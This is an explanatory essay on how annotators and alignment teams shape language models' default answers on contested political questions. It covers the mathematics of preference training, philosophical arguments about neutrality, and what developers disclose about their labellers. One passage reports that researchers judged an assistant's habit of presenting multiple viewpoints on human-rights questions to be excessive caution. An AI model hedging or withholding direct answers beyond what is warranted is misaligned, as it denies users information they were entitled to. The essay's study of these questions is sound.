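# Whose values alignment encodes: annotators, developers and what counts as neutral in language models

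## How human judgements become a model's default answers

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people ask them about immigration, abortion and war as well as recipes and spreadsheets. Developers want the assistants to be helpful, to do no harm and to be even-handed where people disagree. These aims do not determine a single answer to a question about immigration, so somebody has to decide which answers meet them. The developer then has to train the model to give such answers by default, meaning when the user has not asked for a particular slant. Researchers call this work alignment.

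Two groups make most of the decisions. Annotators are paid or recruited by a developer to write example answers, or to rate and compare answers for training. The alignment team is the developer's own staff, who choose the annotators, write their instructions and set the model's intended behaviour. The question is whether an assistant trained this way can be neutral, meaning that it favours no side of a dispute, or can only be neutral by these people's standards.

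### The base model and the example answers

Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Nobody marks answers as good or bad at this stage, though staff choose the documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which the company cleaned and filtered.

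A base model can continue a question in many ways, and a developer wants only some of them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not assert half the time. Alignment training, or post-training, is everything done to a base model to shape how it answers.

Alignment usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. Someone has to choose the prompts and write the answers. Hired contractors wrote them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but the examples can also come from another model. The choice of examples can affect how a model answers political questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same base models on two popular public collections of examples and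 then asked them questions such as whether to stop immigration. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, pushed the models towards neutral answers, while Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, pushed them towards supportive ones. The collections leaned the same way. On the disputed topics, 72% of the sampled WildChat items were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive. Their compilers mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so a team that uses one of them for that purpose may also give its model a political stance without noticing.

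### Comparisons, from people or from a model

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so in the next stage the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and an annotator chooses between them or ranks them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators four to nine answers at a time for the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. The alignment team has already chosen the annotators and told them what to look for, so Ouyang and colleagues described their model as aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

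A model can take the annotator's place, which is known as AI feedback. An Anthropic memo on Constitutional AI, the company's version of this method, contrasts crowdworkers who choose between two outputs with a system that evaluates its own outputs against a list of written principles. That list has since grown into a long document. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and called it the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic said Claude uses the constitution to write example answers and rank possible responses for training later models. Crowd workers still do "preference selection", according to the Claude Opus 5 system card, but much of the decision now rests with whoever writes the constitution and with the model that applies it when two principles conflict.

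OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that any employee may propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group of staff from across the company approves the result. The Spec includes objectivity among its defaults, which are the assistant's best guesses at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI also explains why it does not leave these choices to ever more capable models: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. It acknowledges that the Spec is a target its models do not yet fully meet.

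Some comparisons involve no judgement of the individual answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an openly published training recipe in which the developers chose two models to compare, then labelled the large model's answers as preferred and the much smaller model's as rejected. They used these comparisons to train the reasoning version of Olmo 3. This improved its mathematics and code, as they intended, but it may also have picked up the larger model's habits on disputed questions.

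### From comparisons to a score

Whoever supplies the comparisons, the developer has to turn them into something that can guide training on prompts nobody has rated. The classic tool is a reward model, a second model trained to give any answer a numerical score, its reward. Developers usually fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

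P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gap between the rewards matters, and the gap equals the log odds of the preference:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[ P / (1 − P) ]

Equal rewards mean an even split among raters, and a reward about 0.85 higher for answer A means that 70% prefer it. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for who the raters are. The same 70% can come from a pool where everyone mildly prefers A or from one where seven people in ten are firmly for A and three are firmly against. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. They argue that when raters hold different values, fitting a reward amounts to aggregating preferences, as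 a voting rule does.

### From the score to the answers

Preference optimization is the stage that trains the model towards the answers raters preferred. If the developer asked only for the highest reward, the best solution would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that such a model ignores minority preferences altogether. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The training objective becomes

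average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. The developer sets β (beta), the price of straying. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task.

This objective has an exact solution. Write p₀ for an answer's probability under the starting model and p for its probability after training. Then

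p(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into minimising the average of ln[p / (p₀ exp(r/β))]. Putting Z into the denominator rewrites that average as the divergence between p and the solution above, minus ln Z, which does not depend on p. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same.

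So an answer's final probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). The "base" here is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, which means that the writers of the example answers have a hand in p₀. Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly, but it aims at the same solution. (Halpern and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here, so their large values correspond to small ones in this notation.)

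### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Half the time, the starting model lays out considerations on each side (the hedged answer), and half the time it takes a position (the committed answer). Beta is 0.1.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the hedged answer. The reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8.47, so the odds of the trained model giving the hedged answer are exp(8.47), or about 4,780 to 1, and it does so 99.98% of the time. If only 40% of raters prefer the hedged answer, the gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, the odds fall to about 0.017 to 1, and the model gives that answer 1.7% of the time.

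With an even start, the model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, here the tenth power. Other values of β soften the effect:

| Raters who prefer the hedged answer | Hedged answers at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% | 31% | 40% |
| 45% | 12% | 40% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 84% | 70% |

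A small change in the rater pool can thus reverse a default. In a pool of forty, replacing four people who prefer the hedged answer with four who don't cuts support for that answer from 55% to 45%, and its share of the model's output from 88% to 12%. When 30% of raters prefer the committed answer, users see it only about once in 4,800 replies, and they could not tell from those replies that the raters were split.

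Many developers strengthen this effect. Halpern and colleagues report that prominent projects replace divided votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label.

The starting model can also work against the raters' majority preference. If the example answers have already taught it to hedge 99% of the time, training on the preferences of a pool in which only 40% favour hedging lowers that figure to about 63%, so the model still hedges in most replies. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one answer with certainty and the raters' preference makes no difference. Raising β is therefore not a simple remedy for the lost minority, because it keeps the model closer to what it learned from the example answers.

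Most prompts have more than two possible answers, and the method used to turn comparisons into rewards can then affect which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every answer, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by how often raters prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Suppose 55% of raters rank a supportive answer first, a hedged one second and an opposed one last, while the other 45% rank them hedged, opposed, supportive. A majority prefers the supportive answer to the hedged one, but the hedged answer earns the higher reward because it is preferred to a random alternative 72.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the supportive one. An assistant's habit of hedging may come partly from this rule, as well as from anyone's belief that hedging is fair.

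The outcome also depends on which answers the raters see. If the sample held nine wordings of the supportive answer instead of one, and raters had no preference among them, the supportive answer would overtake the hedged one even though no rater had changed their mind.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These figures assume a perfectly fitted reward model, full optimization and no other training data, none of which holds in actual training. A reward model learns from a small sample of comparisons and has to score prompts and answers that no one rated. Developers also build it from an existing language model, so it starts with what that model has already learned. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with identical preference data. Those built on Gemma gave relatively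 higher scores to words about relationships, and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement. More comparisons narrowed the gap but did not close it for every pair of starting models they tried.

Optimization is also imperfect, and the comparisons may contain little information about the disputed question. In the standard preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style, and training on them barely changed the stances that the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning. When the team built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization shifted the model's stances considerably, while an older method that uses a separate reward model hardly did. The hedged and committed answers above were written to differ in stance, so the example gives raters more influence than they have in much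 ordinary training.

Other training data also dilute the influence of the people who compare answers. The Olmo 3 developers follow the preference stage with further training on tasks that include mathematics and code. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind traced most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to the base model and supervised fine-tuning together, though it cautioned against extending the finding to other model families. If the same holds for answers on contested subjects, the people who write or select the fine-tuning examples matter more than those who compare answers.

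The formulas show how strongly a group's judgements could shape a model's default answers, but their actual influence must be measured. Measuring outputs can test the causal claim that the values of annotators and alignment teams show up in them, but it cannot alone settle the separate conceptual claim that no standard of neutrality exists apart from some group's values.

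## The argument that neutrality is relative to a group

The conceptual claim comes from political philosophy, where people have long argued over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. For a language model, the argument has four premises:

1. "Neutral" has several senses, and one answer can be neutral in one sense and biased in another.
2. Before anyone can judge an answer, someone has to decide which questions count as contested and which positions deserve a hearing.
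3. Nothing apart from some group's values settles these choices.
4. For a language model, the annotators and the alignment team make them.

If all four premises hold, a model can be neutral only by the standards of the people who trained it. The last premise is causal and the other three are conceptual. Someone could accept those three and still hold that the standard comes from the millions of people whose writing went into the base model.

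Most of the philosophy on neutrality concerns governments. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, apply it to AI developers because they think the abstract principles carry over to private actors. That step is open to question. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, wanted officials and candidates to defend fundamental political decisions with reasons that all citizens could share, which he called public reason. But Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, exempted media of every kind from this requirement, and a chat assistant is arguably closer to a newspaper than to a court. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues more directly for neutral assistants, on the grounds that people will soon get most of their political information from AI systems and that no product designer can work out the right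 moral stance on every issue in every country.

### Aim, treatment and effect

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) divides a decision into the intention, the policy itself and the policy's effects. A policy is neutral in aim if it is not meant to make any outlook more or less successful. It is neutral in effect if, compared with some baseline, it leaves no outlook more successful than its rivals. Patten adds neutrality of treatment, which requires the policy to accommodate rival outlooks equally, regardless of its purpose or effects.

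An established church shows why a neutral aim is not enough. Legislators may give the majority's church special privileges without believing its teachings, because they expect the link to strengthen the state's authority. They have plainly favoured a religion even though they weren't trying to promote one. Similarly, a company that made its assistant praise the governing party to keep its licence would favour that party without aiming to promote it.

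Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, since hardly any policy meets it. Patten imagines a local authority that opens a field to every team sport. If most residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, the softball players gain a place to play but the cricketers still have too few players for a game, even though the rule treats both alike. Similarly, Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, notes that liberal freedoms often lead people to abandon their religion even where the law has no such purpose. Defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

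Three invented answers to the question whether a country should admit fewer immigrants show how the senses come apart:

| Answer | Neutral in aim | Neutral in treatment | Neutral in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each side's case equal care, and more readers move towards one side | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakens one side's case until equal numbers of readers move each way | Yes | No | Yes |
| Praises government policy, only because the company fears for its licence, and wins readers over to it | Yes | No | No |

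A developer could build the assistant in the second row. Stray describes how to train a model to have no effect on voting intentions. The developer would measure how conversations change those intentions, adjust the model and repeat. The resulting model would argue against users who are changing their minds, or hide information from them, however good their reasons. In an experiment from early 2024 that Stray recounts, conversations with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray does not treat the shift as proof of bias, because good arguments could have caused it.

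Equal treatment is a better target, but somebody has to decide what counts as equal. In Patten's example, a philanthropist can give two projects the same sum or give each whatever would make them equally successful. Money is easy to count, but a model answering a question about immigration could give each side the same number of words, the same number of arguments or an equally strong best argument, and two fair-minded editors might choose differently.

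The premise that "neutral" has more than one sense is true, but it proves little on its own, because a developer can remove the ambiguity by saying which sense it means.

### Which questions and which positions

Nobody expects an assistant to give both sides of whether Paris is in France. A developer who wants balance on contested questions needs some way to recognise them. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, uses a measure that ties controversy to a particular population. If people choose between two stances, with shares p and q, then

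contention = 4pq

The score is 1 when people divide evenly and 0 when they all agree. In a country where 95% of people hold one view, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.19. Rystrøm gives the example of gun control, which divides Americans but which Danes barely debate. The formula doesn't specify whose opinions to count or how high the score must be before an assistant should balance its answer.

Fisher and colleagues had to settle this themselves when they tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They wrote 48 questions based on the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that each needed a direct answer, with no balancing of viewpoints. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, which the researchers treated as excessive caution. Someone who thinks that societies may legitimately differ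 over these rights would prefer Claude's answers.

Counting opinions can also give a result that looks terrible later. Americans in the 1850s were divided over slavery, and Senator Stephen Douglas wanted national politics to stay out of the moral dispute. Few people now think that balance was the right response. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, asks how a liberalism that sets moral disagreement aside can oppose slavery without presupposing a moral view of its own.

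Once a question counts as contested, someone has to list the positions. Rawls held that free institutions normally produce many conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. Fisher and colleagues say that he left "reasonable" vague on purpose, but he gave a basic requirement in a 1997 essay in the expanded *Political Liberalism*: a reasonable doctrine accepts constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. Stray asks instead whether many people hold a position, or whether it has consequences for many people. That test would include a mass movement that wants to abolish elections, which Rawls would exclude, but it may leave out a tiny pacifist sect that meets his requirement. An alignment team in a one-party state would be unlikely to adopt Rawls's requirement, which is one reason to compare models built in different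 countries.

On this argument, these decisions come before any answer. An assistant can be perfectly fair to every position on its list and still favour the people who wrote the list.

### The problem of the baseline

The most disputed premise is that only some group's values can settle such choices. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz argued for something close to it in *The morality of freedom* (1986). He used the case of two quarrelling children who each ask their father for support. The older and stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Neutrality here is unfair to the weaker child, so Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different.

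Raz's next example concerns what neutrality requires. Uruguay had no dealings with Somalia or Ethiopia when those countries were at war. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Sending nothing favours neither country if the baseline is the existing absence of trade, but it hinders the country with the shortage if the baseline is what Uruguay could have sent. According to Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz held that there are always such conflicting baselines and "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others".

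Whether an assistant is neutral when it declines to discuss a referendum also depends on what the refusal is compared with. The refusal helps neither side compared with having no assistant at all, but an answer would have done more for the side whose case voters had not yet heard.

Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, replied that the parties' rational expectations set the baseline. If neither country had counted on supplies from Uruguay, withholding them did not hinder either one. Iwasa answers that expectations can differ even in the same circumstances. A developer could narrow the differences by publishing a rule so that users know what to expect, but the developer would still have chosen the rule.

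Taking a middle position does not avoid the problem. Fisher and colleagues point out that the moderate view between left and right is itself a political position. Iwasa makes a similar point with arithmetic. If one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a state that supplies 1 is equally far from what each wants. Add a third person who wants exactly 1, and no amount is equally far from all three. This result depends partly on using a single scale, because on a flat map there is a point equally far from any three places that do not lie on a line. With four places, there is usually no such point. Iwasa also notes that the state could come close to equality by supplying 1,000 units, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what the three people want and of no use to any of them. Refusing to answer is neutral in much the same way, since it treats people almost equally but helps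 none of them.

Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, while Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and build their proposals on it. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality depend on a baseline, because people can then judge which of two answers is closer to neutral only after agreeing on that baseline.

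The political theorist Chantal Mouffe offers a different reason to doubt neutrality. In Stray's summary, her "agonistic" theory of democracy assumes that factions have incompatible values and goals, and asks them to treat one another as adversaries to compete with rather than enemies to destroy. If she is right, factions may have no shared viewpoint from which to agree on which answers are fair. Calling one faction's idea of fairness neutral would then hide a political choice, so neutrality would be questionable as an ideal as well as hard to achieve. Stray draws a more practical lesson from Mouffe, that excluding even repugnant factions from democratic life risks a collapse into brute power politics.

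### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that complete neutrality is impossible. They argue that even the ideal of neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. They add that a model can be neutral on average but slanted in a particular reply, because it writes by sampling from probabilities. They propose eight techniques at three levels, covering a single output, one system across all its outputs, and the whole ecosystem of models in use.

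| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose information, and one-sided refusals bias the system |
| Output | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Users may be confused, or read a bare fact as an endorsement |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to define "reasonable", and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
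| Output | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels the bias | The content can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently across users and similar topics | It cannot adapt to the user, and may be consistently biased |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Users who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
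| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users may be confused, and some models may be unsafe |

Fisher and colleagues judge each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control.

Some of the eight ways to approximate neutrality require opposite behavior, although the word "approximate" suggests that they share a goal. Under uniform neutrality, a model gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer, whereas under reflective neutrality it gives each an answer that suits their views. Reflective neutrality therefore makes every user a reference group of one, with the user's own judgement as the standard for a good answer. Diversity has a different weakness, because Fisher and colleagues define it as a high enough variance among the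 answers of different models. Nine models that lean one way and one that leans far the other way could meet that condition.

Someone also has to choose the technique for each question. Fisher and colleagues consider using a fixed decision tree, which may carry its designers' biases, and letting users pick the responses they prefer, which may favour the majority. Their techniques make the choice of standard more explicit, but people still have to make it.

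### Maximum equal approval

Stray's definition of neutrality, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published in 2025, leaves much of the judgement to the people in the dispute. The developer surveys each side and asks whether an answer fairly includes its perspective, among others. An answer can pass this test more easily than one based on whether people agree with it or would have written it. Stray calls a yes "approval", and the most neutral answer is the one with the highest approval that is equal across the sides. The definition adapts Wikipedia's policy of a neutral point of view, under which editors seek wording that all the main participants accept as a fair account of their views.

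Maximum equal approval differs from ordinary preference training, which ignores who the raters are. Suppose 90% of a country is on one side of a dispute. If 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority approve of an answer, its overall approval is 73%. A second answer, approved by 60% of each side, has 60% approval overall. The first answer would rank higher under pooled ratings, but the second ranks higher under maximum equal approval. To apply maximum equal approval, a developer has to record which side each rater is on.

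Stray's definition doesn't settle whether equal approval matters more than higher approval on every side. Suppose 60% of each side approve one answer, while 75% of one side and 62% of the other approve another. Strict equality selects the first, even though more people on both sides approve the second. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would favor the second.

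The measure also shows exactly how neutrality can be relative. In this invented example, each cell gives the approval of the two sides in a dispute:

| | First country | Second country | Both, pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% and 60% | 75% and 30% | 67.5% and 45% |
| Answer B | 70% and 50% | 50% and 70% | 60% and 60% |

Answer A meets the equality condition only in the first country. Answer B meets it for the two populations combined, but not in either country alone. A developer has to either give everyone the same answer and decide which population counts, or give each country a different answer and defend the difference. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

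Neutrality can be relative to a group without being arbitrary, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. Once someone has fixed the population, the sides and the survey question, whether an answer has equal approval is a matter of fact. The developer's staff would get the same result whatever values they held, provided they ran the survey honestly. Stray's standard still depends on people, but on the sides in the dispute rather than on whoever trained the model.

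Some decisions remain with the developer. Stray thinks it may be practical to survey as few as three to five groups, so someone has to choose which groups to leave out. On the most heated subjects, people see bias even in careful reporting, and the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side. The case for counting the sides equally also rests on the moral idea that people who disagree deserve equal respect.

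### Facts, disagreement and fair procedures

Some disputes have a factual answer that doesn't depend on who accepts it. An assistant that says the earth is round is not taking sides in any objectionable way. Stray would leave out the arguments for a flat earth for most users, but would include them for a user who believes in one, or when an important policy depended on the question. This is a rule about whom to include in a discussion, and it doesn't change the fact that the earth is round.

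Climate change is a harder case. Rystrøm asks whether a neutral model should follow the scientific consensus or acknowledge scepticism. Evidence can settle whether human activity is warming the planet, but not how much a country should pay to slow the warming. The objection therefore limits the argument's scope, because the values of annotators or alignment teams do not decide what is true.

Requiring accuracy rules out some answers but does not determine which of the rest is neutral. Stray points out that people can mislead with only true statements by choosing which facts to include and how to frame them. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model answers that the current share is 30%, the user may take the figure as a recommendation. Accuracy can also conflict with equal approval, since people who believe something false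 may accept only an answer that treats it as possibly true. Stray expects people who care about accuracy to rate inaccurate answers lower, which would ease the conflict where both sides care about accuracy.

Disagreement about neutrality does not prove that neutrality is relative. Two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis even when one of them is right. Raz goes further and argues that there are no rational grounds for choosing a baseline, but some philosophers offer such grounds. Patten defends equal treatment because it gives people a fair opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life. He admits that this value is not itself neutral, but he does not see that as a problem. He considers neutrality "downstream" of other values, meaning that people can have partisan or moral reasons for a neutral policy. For example, a country might stay out of its neighbours' quarrel to please an ally.

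Raz's examples support the claim that choosing a standard of neutrality requires a value judgement. The argument's weakest step is moving from there to the stronger claim that such judgements only ever belong to some group and that none is better than another. If equal respect is a sound principle, a standard based on it applies even to people who reject it. Whether moral principles can be sound in that way is an old philosophical question that studies of language models will not answer.

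Procedural neutrality, which requires only that the same rules apply to everyone, may be possible even if the relativist is right about values. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* reports that the philosopher Charles Larmore distinguished neutral principles from a neutral justification for them, and thought John Stuart Mill's principles were neutral between ideas of the good life but Mill's defence of them was not. Iwasa, following the legal scholar Michael Perry, replies that any justification of neutral politics favours one conception of politics over its rivals. This is an objection to the idea of a neutral justification, but the rules may still be neutral in the procedural sense. For example, a referee can apply the rules of football evenly without having a neutral reason to prefer football to tennis.

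One procedural test for an assistant is to swap the parties' names in a request and compare the answers. Anyone can run it and get the same result, whatever their politics. The test is less convincing when the two sides are not equivalent. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a uniformly neutral model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. But someone has to decide that the two are comparable, and a reader who thinks one president behaved far worse will see equal warmth as bias. Procedural neutrality is most convincing when it requires little judgement of this kind, as when people in different states ask where to register to vote.

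### What the causal claim adds

Another objection to the argument is that a value's origin does not show that it is biased. A model may have learned from a few dozen contractors not to insult people, but the contractors' politics do not make this rule partisan. Patten's downstream account, under which a policy can be neutral even when the reasons behind it are not, supports this objection.

The best reply is that origins matter when different but equally qualified people would have produced a different result. If a model hedges on abortion because of who was available to rate its answers that month, the developer cannot defend the hedging just by saying that raters preferred it. The history removes one reason for trusting the answer, though it does not prove the answer wrong. This reply depends on evidence about what other raters would have chosen.

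Even if neutrality is relative to some group, philosophy alone can't establish which group a particular model reflects. It could be the annotators, the alignment team, the people who wrote the base model's training text or those who wrote the example answers. Only evidence about training can distinguish these possibilities, or show how much difference replacing one group would make. If groups with opposed politics led to the same answer to a question, the relativity would matter little in practice for that question.

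Finding a political lean in a model does not show what caused it. Rystrøm compared the answers of Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements, with those of users of an American voting-advice website. Delphi's answers were 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' answers than to those of all users together, and 14 points further from Republicans'. Rystrøm suggests that the crowd workers, who were often young and female, may explain the lean. But the website's users were probably unrepresentative too, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured lean comes from Delphi and how much from the users it was compared with.

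Comparing two versions of a model avoids part of this difficulty. If researchers change only the raters, they can measure how far the model's answers move without deciding which answers are neutral. Such an experiment can show that raters influence the model, but it cannot show that neutrality is relative to a group, because a model could follow its raters closely whether or not some of them were right about what is neutral. Finding no influence from the raters would not refute the claim either, since the model's standard could have come from someone else.

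## What developers' records say about who labels and under what instructions

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper has a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", which lists several groups besides the annotators. Later developers have seldom addressed the question so directly.

### The people behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a labelling company. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers tested applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful answers. They also checked how often applicants agreed with the researchers' own labels, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, according to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model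 against a reward model.) The researchers' views therefore affected who was hired, before anyone had labelled training data.

Once hired, two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Very different patterns of disagreement could produce this figure. Every comparison might have split the contractors about 84 to 16, or they might have been unanimous on 45% of the comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it was impossible to tell from the training data which ones were contentious.

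The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They prioritized helpfulness during training but told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages without changing their opinion of either.

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers didn't test their explanation by giving other contractors different instructions.

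Ouyang and colleagues described whose preferences their model was aligned to. Contractors wrote examples and compared answers. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they said the model was also aligned to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. Customers supplied most of the prompts, which determined what the contractors had to judge. These customers did not represent everyone the model might affect, since most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues said they had shown that their technique could align a model to a "specific human reference group" for a specific application, but they did not claim to have chosen the right group.

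Two of their tests suggest that it made little difference which contractors did the labeling. A second group from the same companies, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the first group. The team also divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of contractors in the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

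The tests provide little evidence about politics, however. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and people who agree about which story is better may still disagree about immigration. Contractors also marked whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but such answers were too rare for the team to find significant differences between models.

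### What developers disclose now

A similar account is hard to put together for most current assistants. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish, including the instructions they gave to data workers. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

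The average had been 58 a year earlier. At least part of the fall came from changes to the index, since the researchers had added new companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes, made several criteria stricter. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most or all developers stayed opaque across two editions. Some companies may have little to disclose, since several told the index's researchers in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data.

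Even the number of annotators is often uncertain. Someone working with the raters at one of Google's contractors estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten companies (The Nation, 2025). Google has not published a figure. xAI employed its annotators directly and had about 1,500 until September 2025, when it dismissed a third of them, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. It continued to hire specialists in subjects such as medicine and finance. Such a change may improve medical answers, but it also changes who judges political answers if the same people rate both.

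Official disclosures can be too general to show who judged a model's answers or what those people were asked to look for. Apple (2026), for example, lists the sources of its training data as public material, licensed or purchased data, open-source data, user studies and synthetic data.

### Instructions that reached the press

Journalists have obtained some of the missing instructions. Business Insider investigated what xAI told its annotators, whom the company calls "AI tutors". According to CBS News's account of the investigation, xAI instructed the tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its assistant, Grok. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge answers on feminism and socialism. In the onboarding documents, xAI also wrote that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms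 or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

To follow the last of these rules, a tutor must decide which debates have only one good side. The reported instructions give some guidance, but the faults they name are mostly ones that conservatives complain about. Tutors must mark answers for "cancel culture", for example, even if they had never thought about it before.

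Instructions of this kind could matter more than the choice of raters. In the earlier example of forty raters, replacing four was enough to reverse the model's default answer. A line in a manual that made four of them vote the other way would have the same effect.

The other well-documented case concerns Apple. Politico compared the guidelines that annotators used in 2024 with a version from March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. About 200 people in Barcelona worked under these guidelines for Transperfect, a contractor. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the new version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan, among other subjects, to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave annotators more detail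 on handling questions about Trump, but left the model's intended behaviour towards him unchanged.

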